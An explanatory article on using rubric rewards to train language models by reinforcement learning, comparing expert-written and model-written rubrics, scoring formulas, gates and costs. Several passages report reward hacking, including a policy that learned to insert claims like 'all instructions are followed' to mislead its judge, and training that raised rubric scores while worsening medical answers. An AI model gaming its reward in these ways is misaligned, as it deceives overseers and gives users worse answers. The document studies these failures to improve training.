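# Rubric Rewards in Reinforcement Learning, and Who Should Write the Rubrics

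## How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric reward is a method of scoring a language model's answers during training. A person or another model writes a list of criteria for a good answer to a prompt, usually with weights. A second language model checks each answer against the list, and the training algorithm uses the resulting score to make similar answers more or less likely. Developers took up the method in 2025 and 2026 for tasks that have no single correct answer, such as medical advice, research reports and creative writing. What the model learns depends on the list, and researchers disagree about who should write it. Some want experts to write it, some want language models to, and some want people to supply a small amount of material that language models then extend.

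### Rewards before rubrics

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), drawing one, and repeating. Its initial training makes text that people have already written more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own answers to a prompt, a reward function gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No one has to write an ideal answer for the policy to copy. But the policy learns whatever raises the number, including bad behavior that a flawed reward function scores highly.

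The most dependable reward functions are ordinary programs. A program can compare the last line of a solution with the known result, or run code against its tests. These verifiable rewards drove much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes this to fixed rules being harder to exploit than neural networks, which lets developers train longer and on more data. But verifiable rewards only work when a program can check the result. Liu, Jin and colleagues, in *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of May 2026, use the research report as an example of a task where it can't. They describe a good report as one that covers the question, draws on reliable sources, keeps its facts consistent and presents them clearly, qualities for which there is no answer key.

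For such tasks, the older method is a preference reward model. People, or sometimes other models, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network learns from many such choices to give any answer a single score. The method works in any domain where someone can choose between two answers, but the score leaves out the reason for the choice. If an answer about chest pain scores low, a developer can't tell from the score whether the problem was a wrong drug, a missing warning or a curt tone, and has to collect new comparisons to make the warning count for more. Preference reward models also learn accidental patterns in their data. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists answer length, formatting quirks and annotator biases.

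A developer can also skip the preference data and ask a strong language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. This is cheaper, but the developer still cannot see what standard the rating model applies. Liu and colleagues describe such ratings as often unreliable and inconsistent.

A rubric is a written standard for judging answers. The word comes from education, where a rubric lists the aspects of an essay to mark and describes good work on each. In training, each criterion is normally a statement that an answer either satisfies or doesn't, such as "recommends calling emergency services". A generic rubric is used for every prompt, while a prompt-specific rubric is written for one prompt and can name the facts a good answer should contain. A language model, called the judge, checks the answer against the rubric. Either the rubric or the judge can be bad while the other is good.

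The idea is older than its current name. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced many human labels on harmful answers with a written list of principles, which a language model applied when it compared answers. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) broke a safety policy into small statements that a language model could check, and turned the results into part of the reward. Wolfe explains that safety teams adopted this approach first because their requirements change often and editing a list costs less than collecting preference data again. In July 2025, Viswanathan and colleagues' *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* applied checklists to instructions in general. A model extracts a checklist from the user's request alone, with no preference pairs, and Liu and colleagues report that the resulting criteria did better than a single-score reward model. Viswanathan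 and colleagues used their checklists for preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared the same month, used the rubric score directly in reinforcement learning.

### The training loop

Later methods are usually compared with the setup in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so its details are a good guide to how the loop runs. Before any training, Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. For each prompt, the model was given a reference answer, meaning an answer treated as good. The instructions called for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the models wrote 7.5 on average.

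Training then repeats one cycle. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, receives a prompt and writes 16 different answers to it. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the prompt, one of the answers and the rubric. In the explicit version of the method it checks each criterion independently and returns 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. A weighted average turns these verdicts into the reward:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

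Here cⱼ is the verdict on criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't outweigh a prompt with seven.

In the implicit version no one computes a sum. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating:

r = f(x, y, d₁, …, dₖ)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, d₁ to dₖ the criteria with their category labels, and f the judge. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions tell the judge to consider all the criteria holistically and give a whole number from 1 to 10, which they then rescale to lie between 0 and 1. This removes the need to choose numerical weights by hand. It also removes the record of which criterion cost the answer its points, which was a large part of the reason for having a rubric. And it is cheaper: 16 answers and 7.5 criteria make 120 separate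 checks for one prompt, against 16 overall ratings. There are compromises in between. The experiments in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), for instance, put up to four criteria into each request to the judge.

A verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. Set k = 1 in the explicit formula, and let c₁ be a program that returns 1 when the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Then r = w₁c₁ / w₁ = c₁, the verifiable reward, for any positive weight w₁. The formula does not require a language model to check every criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a number, a time or a position, a language model only extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. They assigned 61% of the criteria in their judge's training data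 to a program. When they removed the program and had the model do the whole check, the share of deliberately deceptive answers that got undeserved credit rose from 18.0% to 21.2%. The difference is modest, but a policy can exploit the same loophole thousands of times during training.

The last step is the update. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the algorithm computes an advantage:

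Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Because the advantage depends on how a reward compares with the group's mean, the algorithm discourages an answer that scores 0.8 if the other answers in its group score 0.9. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

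### What "Rubrics as Rewards" found

The main comparison holds the policy and the judge fixed and changes what the judge receives. In the baseline, GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric variant, the implicit one, beat the direct ratings by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives the same figures.

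The larger gain, on HealthBench, deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards during training and graded the benchmark answers. The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, mostly avoids this problem because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong. Most of the rubric's lead in the main experiment also disappeared when the baseline judge, still without a rubric, could compare each answer with a reference answer. The lead returned in a smaller experiment that trained on HealthBench's own prompts, where the rubric variant scored 35.9%, the comparison with a reference answer 31.7% and plain ratings 23.9%.

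Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with a fixed rubric that asked for every answer to be correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than the policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics. The four criteria are reasonable, but they seem to add little, since a judge would presumably look for these qualities anyway. Gunjal and colleagues explain the result by saying that generic criteria miss both what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes that answers to it typically make.

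Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. With the small Qwen-7B-Instruct as judge, the trained policy scored 22.0% under plain ratings and 26.7% under a rubric. With GPT-4o-mini the score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%, and with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen it rose by a tenth of a point. The structure of the rubric seemed to matter less than one might expect. On a HealthBench subset, policies trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%, those trained without the importance labels 38.8%, and those trained on the essential criteria alone 34.9%. None of these figures has an error bar, so the higher score without the labels may well be noise, but there is no sign that the labels helped.

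### A worked example

A prompt about sodium bicarbonate in the medical dataset illustrates the scoring arithmetic, though it isn't treatment advice. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (far too much acid in the blood), with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The question is how much bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq over the four hours because rapid correction is dangerous.

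GPT-4o's rubric for this prompt has seven criteria. For the explicit formula, Gunjal and colleagues gave each category of criteria a fixed weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A pitfall describes a mistake, here failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. They phrased pitfalls positively for scoring, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

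| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
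| Interprets the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall, in positive form | 0.9 |
| Total | | 5.3 |

Suppose the policy writes four answers (the real runs used 16). The first meets every criterion. The second does the calculation, explains partial correction and warns about overcorrection, but misses one criterion because it never states the recommended dose. The third applies the formula, states the dose and shows its steps. The fourth meets only the two essential criteria.

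| Answer | Points | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all seven criteria | 5.3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Lacks only the dose | 4.3 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Both essentials and the calculation steps | 2.7 | 0.51 | −0.67 |
| Both essentials alone | 2.0 | 0.38 | −1.21 |

The question was how much bicarbonate to give. The mean reward is 0.67, and the answer without a dose scored well above it, so GRPO will make that answer more likely. It will make the two shorter answers, which do state the dose, less likely.

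The instructions to the rubric-writing model define an essential criterion as one where, "if missing, the response is invalid", but under the weighted average, missing one lowers the score by only 19%.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of judging or weighting. A strict judge might also fail the second answer on the calculation steps, because the full wording of that criterion mentions the adjusted dose. The reward would then drop to 0.68 and the advantage to 0.16, which is still positive. The original rubric's numerical weights, from 1 to 5, produce the same ranking. The dose criterion would need a weight of about 2, twice its current weight, to push the second answer below the group's mean, and more than 3.3 to put it last. The result does depend on the other answers in the group. Among fifteen nearly perfect answers, the one without a dose would fall below the mean, and the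 policy would learn to avoid it. The problem therefore arises while the policy is still poor at the task.

The same sum can also give equal rewards to answers with different faults. An answer that gives the dose but leaves out the explanation of partial correction (0.7) and the remark about the base deficit (0.3) earns 0.81, as does the answer without a dose. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally that different patterns of verdicts collapse into one reward, and that fixed points ignore how well a criterion separates the answers being graded. The paper borrows a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it discriminates, and uses the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality. The model can also be used to choose which criteria to check.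 With half the checks, the average score across four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full rubric.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that graded verdicts can also give equally weighted criteria unequal influence, because the gap between good and bad scores can vary from one criterion to the next. This can happen even when the judge separates good from bad correctly on every criterion.

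### Gates and vetoes

One remedy is a gate, which sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the others. Yu and colleagues compute the weighted sum as usual, then multiply it by 0 if the answer clearly fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them, and by 1 otherwise.

In the bicarbonate example, the gate lowers the second answer's score from 0.81 to 0. The four advantages become 1.48, −1.32, 0.11 and −0.26. The policy now learns to avoid the answer without a dose, and the answer with both essentials and the calculation is slightly reinforced. The bare answer is still discouraged, which seems right because better ones are available.

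A veto serves a similar purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), as Wolfe describes it, failure on a critical dimension overrides the answer's scores on the others. The system also gives diminishing returns for excess on a single dimension, so an answer can't score well on thoroughness alone. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* goes further and represents the rubric as a graph in which some criteria are prerequisites for others. An answer gets no credit for a later step if the earlier one is missing.

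*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the best evidence that the way criteria are combined matters in real training. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical criteria, keeping their wording fixed and changing only how they were combined. It also scored the model on criteria not used in training, which practising clinicians had written for HealthBench, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the clinicians' criteria. After training on the weighted sum, it scored 26.0, although its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls.

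*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which rewards a criterion the same amount however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about urgency may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to include. Changing only the weights left the score at 25.3. Sorting the same criteria into a few groups, where a group counts only if every criterion in it holds, raised it to 34.9. The full method rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that cancels the whole group. It scored 36.8, a real improvement but still well below the untrained model. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

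A variant with partial credit inside each group of criteria did about as well (36.3), so strict gates are not clearly the answer. Strictness can also weaken training, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of sampled answers that all receive the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group, this happened in about two thirds of the groups of answers.

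Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained gets 95.0% of individual criteria right, but it gets every criterion right on only 87.3% of rubrics, which have about three criteria each. If its errors were independent, a gate on two essential criteria would wrongly give zero to about one good answer in ten. Yu and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on verifiable rewards alone, but those gains are for their whole system, not the gate alone.

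### Separate checks or one overall judgment

The choice between explicit and implicit aggregation raises the more basic question of whether a judge grades better when it checks the criteria one at a time. The evidence for separate checks is weaker than one might expect, given that each is a smaller task.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares several ways of having a language model grade open-ended answers that experts had already scored. The simplest, called the single rubric, puts all the instructions and the scoring scale into one request, much like implicit aggregation. The list-of-items method asks for a yes or no on each criterion in a separate request and adds up the results, like explicit aggregation with equal weights. The report's headline finding, that the single rubric cut grading errors by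 9 to 25 percentage points, is little help in comparing these methods, because the baselines were weaker models that also used a single rubric. Two of the four benchmarks allow a comparison of methods within the same model: one of written questions on biology, and one in which an AI agent tries to order DNA through a company's software. The numbers are average errors relative to the experts' scores, so lower is better.

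| Judge | Biology, one request | Biology, item by item | DNA task, one request | DNA task, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the DNA task, all five models did better when they graded all the items in a single request. On the biology questions, the two large models also did better that way, but the three small ones did better when they graded each item separately. The 95% intervals overlap in every pair, sometimes only slightly, so these differences are uncertain. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. If that's right, it matters for training, where cost pushes developers towards small judges.

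They also had a model break a descriptive rubric into a tree of smaller criteria with fitted weights. On a benchmark of harmful requests, this raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235. The machine-made criteria may have contributed as much to the increase as grading them separately did, since the weights were fitted to synthetic examples, probably too closely. None of the judges in the study was a reasoning model, all are old by now, and grading a fixed set of answers is easier than grading a policy that adapts to the grader.

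*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for checking each criterion separately. Suppose two answers differ on one criterion by an amount Δ. If a judge scores only that criterion, its score reflects the full difference. If it gives one overall verdict, Δ is multiplied by that criterion's share of the verdict and mixed with the differences on all the other criteria. With K equally weighted criteria, the share is 1/K, and the paper estimates the resulting dilution to be on the order of 1/K², or about one part in fifty for a rubric of seven criteria. The policy also receives only the final verdict, which doesn't show which criterion was responsible. The argument is informal and assumes that the judge applies each criterion equally well in both settings, an assumption the RAND comparison puts in doubt.

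So far, the overall judgment has mostly done better in experiments that train a policy. Gunjal and colleagues found it slightly stronger. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scoring the unchanged checklist as a whole gave 36.7 on the clinicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum and 36.8 for the purpose-built method, which uses groups and failure clauses. But in science, where the criteria demand actual derivations, an overall score over the same list recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, while rewriting the criteria into groups recovered 7.5.

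## The case for rubrics written by experts

However its verdicts are added up, a rubric can't reward a quality it leaves out, and advocates of expert-written rubrics think the most important qualities are the easiest to leave out. A patient's question rarely mentions what a doctor would check before answering it. Practitioners learn such things on the job and may never write them down, which leaves a language model little text to learn them from. *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release from mpathic, a clinician-founded company that works with AI labs, makes this argument about suicide risk. Mpathic's chief executive, Grin Lord, says in it that most people don't announce that they are at risk but show it through "subtle behaviors over time that are obvious to human clinicians".

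mpathic's own tests give this some support. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The leading models mostly avoided harmful answers on suicide, but all of them did worse in conversations about eating disorders, where they missed subtle cues. Still, missing a cue in conversation isn't the same as being unable to write a criterion about it. A model that overlooks a sign of an eating disorder halfway through a long chat might well list that sign if someone asked it what to look for.

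Advocates also argue that the reward is the wrong place to save money. A bad criterion in a benchmark produces a misleading score, but in a reward it produces a worse model, because the policy is trained on it at every step. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, only the clinicians' criteria revealed that training had made the model worse. That is a good argument for having experts somewhere in the process, but it doesn't show that they must write the training rubrics, since the experiment used their criteria only as a check.

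Several organisations that publish evidence for expert input also sell that input, including mpathic and Scale AI, whose clinician-written benchmark appears below. However, Scale's researchers also wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used rubrics written by OpenAI's models.

### From draft to finished rubric

The best-known expert rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Its 5,000 conversations came partly from language models and partly from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Physicians wrote criteria for the model's next reply in each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese counterpart, puts the total at 48,562 criteria,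 with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so a physician can mark one mistake as far worse than another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, give a formula for rubrics with penalties of this kind:

r = Σ wᵢvᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), cut off at 0 and 1

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer matches criterion i, and wᵢ is negative when the criterion describes a mistake. If the positive criteria total 25 points, an answer that earns 20 points but loses 10 for dangerous advice scores 10/25, or 0.4.

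Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The rubrics it used contained 35,028 criteria specific to one conversation and 6,152 consensus criteria, which many conversations share. About 30% of all these criteria described content to avoid.

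Developers can also use the consensus criteria to test a language model judge, by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. Physicians checked 29,511 model answers against the 34 criteria and gave 60,896 verdicts, about two per answer. But this test leaves out the conversation-specific criteria, which made up 85% of the rubrics in the Google study and are the main reason for hiring physicians.

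A second expert usually checks the first one's work. For MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Independent drafts take more expert time than a review, but they show which criteria only one specialist thought of. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists took part. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for concentrating on emergencies and relying on broad criteria set in advance. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, though only about the less acute conversations, and concluded that their views could complement clinical judgment but not replace it. Diario TI cautions that OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose its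 own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results.

Other projects begin with a language model's draft. In *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts the rubric, an expert turns the draft into detailed criteria with weights from 1 to 10, and at least one more expert in the field reviews them. Senior experts then spot-check about 30% of the tasks. In *ClinAlign* (2026), GPT-5.1 drafts the criteria, one physician marks any that are wrong, unclear or missing, and a second physician audits the changes. The rubric goes through only if both agree. The 7,034 rubrics needed 1.34 rounds on average and never more than three. They may have needed so few because the drafts were good, or because physicians find it easy to approve a plausible list.

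*MedDialogRubrics* (2026) settles disagreements by vote. Three experts mark each criterion "keep" or "delete", and a criterion needs two "keep" votes to stay. Overlapping criteria are then merged. Voting is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also removes criteria that only one specialist recognises as important, and the case for experts depends on such criteria.

The reviewers for *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work with 71 experts and 32,274 criteria at the drafting stage, checked for correctness and completeness. They also considered whether a grader could assess each criterion from the submitted work, and whether the rubric would wrongly fail a valid alternative solution. The last check is hard to make without seeing some solutions, so for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), certified public accountants tried the rubrics on several models' submissions and revised them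 for fairness and robustness. A senior auditor had written example rubrics for the core areas of an audit, and a model had copied their structure for the remaining tasks.

### DistressBench

Scale AI published DistressBench on October 9, 2026. Its research arm, Scale Labs (2026), describes it as a set of 718 conversations written by clinicians, covering 23 subcategories of suicide and self-harm, with rubrics written by licensed clinicians. *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, a UA.News summary of a TIME report, says that 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the conversations and that Scale tested 25 models. The criteria check whether a model shows empathy, calms the situation, directs the person to someone who can help, avoids moralising and makes clear that it isn't a therapist.

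In about 35% of the test conversations, the models recognised the user's distress but offered no useful resource such as a crisis line. This fits the argument about unstated criteria, since a person in crisis may not ask for a phone number. But suggesting a crisis line takes little specialist knowledge. HealthBench already has a consensus criterion for emergency referrals, and a rubric written by a language model would very probably include one too. The less obvious criteria, such as the one against moralising about suicide, would better test what clinicians add.

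DistressBench also shows a limit of expert knowledge. Its rubric rewards what clinicians currently consider good practice, which may not produce the best outcome for the person. Kelly Zuromski of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line told TIME that people have contacted its service after hearing about it from chatbots, but that it is still unclear how a chatbot should hand someone over and how well such recommendations work.

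### Training on human-written rubrics

HealthBench and DistressBench are tests, and there is much less evidence on training with expert rubrics. The best-known example is less direct than it looks. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, presents a benchmark of 1,645 conversations that tests how well models follow instructions. Annotators from the data vendor Surge wrote the prompts and kept only those on which a model's final reply had failed. The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people reviewed over several rounds.

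One of the expert rubrics in the paper, for a request about hikes in the Ozarks, requires the answer to recommend five to eight hikes, order them from shortest to longest by completion time, and replace two trails from the previous turn. These criteria restate the user's request, so writing them requires careful reading more than professional knowledge. AdvancedIF therefore provides little evidence about criteria that only a practitioner would think of.

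For reinforcement learning, He and colleagues used human-written prompts with rubrics written by a model. To build that model, they had Surge collect thousands of expert rubrics for other prompts and trained Llama 4 Maverick to write similar ones. This raised the model's match with experts' criteria on new prompts from an F1 score of 0.639 to 0.790. F1 combines the share of the model's criteria that experts also wrote with the share of the experts' criteria that the model included.

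The judge, another copy of Llama 4 Maverick, also learned from people. Annotators evaluated answers by giving and explaining a verdict on each criterion. The judge first learned to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. In a second stage of about 14,000 prompts, it was rewarded for matching the annotators' verdicts. Its F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training, so the annotation brought the Llama judge about level with a reasoning model that was already commercially available.

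The policy was again Llama 4 Maverick. It received a reward of 1 if its answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. AdvancedIF scores are the percentage of answers that meet every criterion.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: one complex request | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF: instructions from earlier turns | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF: developer's system instructions | 42.4 | 51.5 |
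| AdvancedIF: average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The gain of 6.7 points on AdvancedIF is substantial, but Surge supplied both the training prompts and the benchmark. The gain was 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations that is probably a better guide. IFEval left little room for improvement. He and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics from the original, untrained generator, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the experts' rubrics and how much from the judge or from reinforcement learning in general.

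Their comparison of reward formulas is relevant to the question of gates, because partial credit averaged 53.6 and all-or-nothing scoring averaged 58.1. However, AdvancedIF counts only complete success, which favours a reward that does the same. The reported average for a mixture of the two rewards is 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8, so at least one number in that row of the table must be wrong.

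Rao and Callison-Burch ran a much smaller experiment that did use a human-written rubric for every prompt. They took the 402 single-request prompts from AdvancedIF, which average 7.44 criteria each, and set aside 81 for validation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. Judging cost about $12 for the whole run, which made five passes through the training prompts.

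The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion went from 21 to 30 out of 81. The answers also became a third shorter, so the policy wasn't just writing more to cover more criteria. But Rao and Callison-Burch measured ten checkpoints on those 81 prompts, picked the best and reported its gain on the same prompts. The highest of ten noisy scores tends to be too high, and the reported p-value of 0.032 isn't adjusted for that. They acknowledge this and call the figure descriptive.

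The training score is another reason for caution. It rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two. When Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain was only 0.023, with a p-value of 0.243, so there may have been a small improvement or none. The clearest progress was on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

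Neither experiment compared its policy with one trained on model-written rubrics for the same prompts. That comparison would measure the value of expert rubrics far better than either gain does.

### What the experts cost

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or one every 17.7 minutes. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric. OpenAI's o3 wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or two cents each. The clinicians were fairly confident that their rubrics captured what good documentation requires, giving them a median rating of 4 out of 5.

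At the clinicians' rate, rubrics for the 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would take 5,900 hours to write and cost $590,000, compared with about $400 for o3. A large AI company could afford this, but most university groups could not. Rubrics for the 402 prompts in Rao and Callison-Burch's run would cost about $12,000, roughly a thousand times what they paid for judging, though people writing instruction-following rubrics presumably wouldn't need to be paid as much as clinicians.

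The advocates' best reply is that a rubric can be reused. Rao and Callison-Burch's policy generated eight answers to each training prompt in each of five passes, so each rubric scored 40 answers. Even at $29.50 per rubric, that costs about 74 cents per answer, and further runs on the same prompts would lower the figure. This may be worth the price if a bad reward can ruin a training run.

But reuse doesn't help with new prompts, and harder tasks take longer. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours on the tasks, answers and rubrics in *FinancialAuditBench*. The supply of specialists also grows more slowly than the demand for training data, which is the main reason some researchers want people to supply only a small seed set.

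### Disagreement and blind spots

Paid experts can still disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the consensus criteria. Knowing which physician gave a verdict and which criterion it concerned left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, and accounting for how particular physicians read particular criteria did not reduce that share. Some of the unexplained variation may come from real differences between the answers. Because no physician judged the same case twice, the analysis can't separate lasting differences of opinion from ordinary inconsistency. It also covers only whether answers met existing criteria, and physicians might agree more, or less, about which criteria belong in a rubric.

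*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench's weights in particular, because its physicians gave no transparent rationale for valuing one criterion above another, so different rubrics may follow different standards. *GAPS* generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines and ties each criterion to published evidence. This makes the standard easier to inspect, but the method relies on the experts who wrote the guidelines and is less useful where no guideline exists.

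Physicians seem to share a standard that lay raters lack, even if they sometimes disagree because they apply it unevenly. In *ClinAlign*, three physicians judged pairs of answers that ordinary users had already compared, and they agreed with one another more often than with the users. A single language model might be more consistent, but it could make the same mistakes every time.

The last objection is that people foresee only some of what a rubric has to cover. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5%, eating disorders for 1.5% and psychosis for 0.9%, or three conversations. A policy trained on those three conversations would learn very little about psychosis, however good their criteria were. Someone had to notice this gap before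 DistressBench and MentalHealthBench could fill part of it.

Training can also expose gaps in a rubric that no one would think of when writing it. In an early run, He and colleagues found that the policy had started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving higher rewards. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem. The new criteria were easy to write, but only after someone had read the policy's answers, so experts who finish their work before training starts will miss such failures.

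## The case for rubrics written by language models

Researchers who want language models to write the rubrics start from the fact that a generated rubric costs less than an expert's. A developer can generate one for every prompt in a training set of any size, and regenerate them all if training exposes a gap. These researchers admit that the first drafts are often poor. The criteria may be vague, overlap, reward the wrong thing or depend on facts the model doesn't have. But the researchers think a better procedure can fix each of these faults without anyone reading the rubrics one by one.

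The largest example here is *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. At the pace and price of the clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, writing that many rubrics would take about 32,000 hours and cost $3.2 million.

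### Vague criteria

A model that sees only the prompt tends to write criteria that fit almost any decent answer, such as "the code is correct". A criterion that every answer in a group satisfies gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues try to sharpen the criteria in three stages.

In the first stage, the rubric-writing model receives the prompt, a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. The principles require each criterion to test one thing, avoid vague terms and be checkable from the answer itself. The sample answer keeps the criteria close to what real answers look like.

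Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write candidate rubrics this way. A model then merges the rubrics, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Li and colleagues say that this "explicitly eliminates single-source bias". That is true only in a narrow sense, because a criterion that all the models overlook will still be missing.

The last stage makes the rubric harder. A model examines two high-scoring answers for qualities that make them exceptional but that the merged rubric doesn't cover, and these become new criteria. "The code is correct" might turn into a requirement to handle a certain edge case in linear time. Under the finished rubrics, even Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the models Li and colleagues trained, scored only about 0.6 on average, so a policy has plenty of room to improve. But a harder criterion isn't always more important, since many short scripts,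 for example, don't need to run in linear time.

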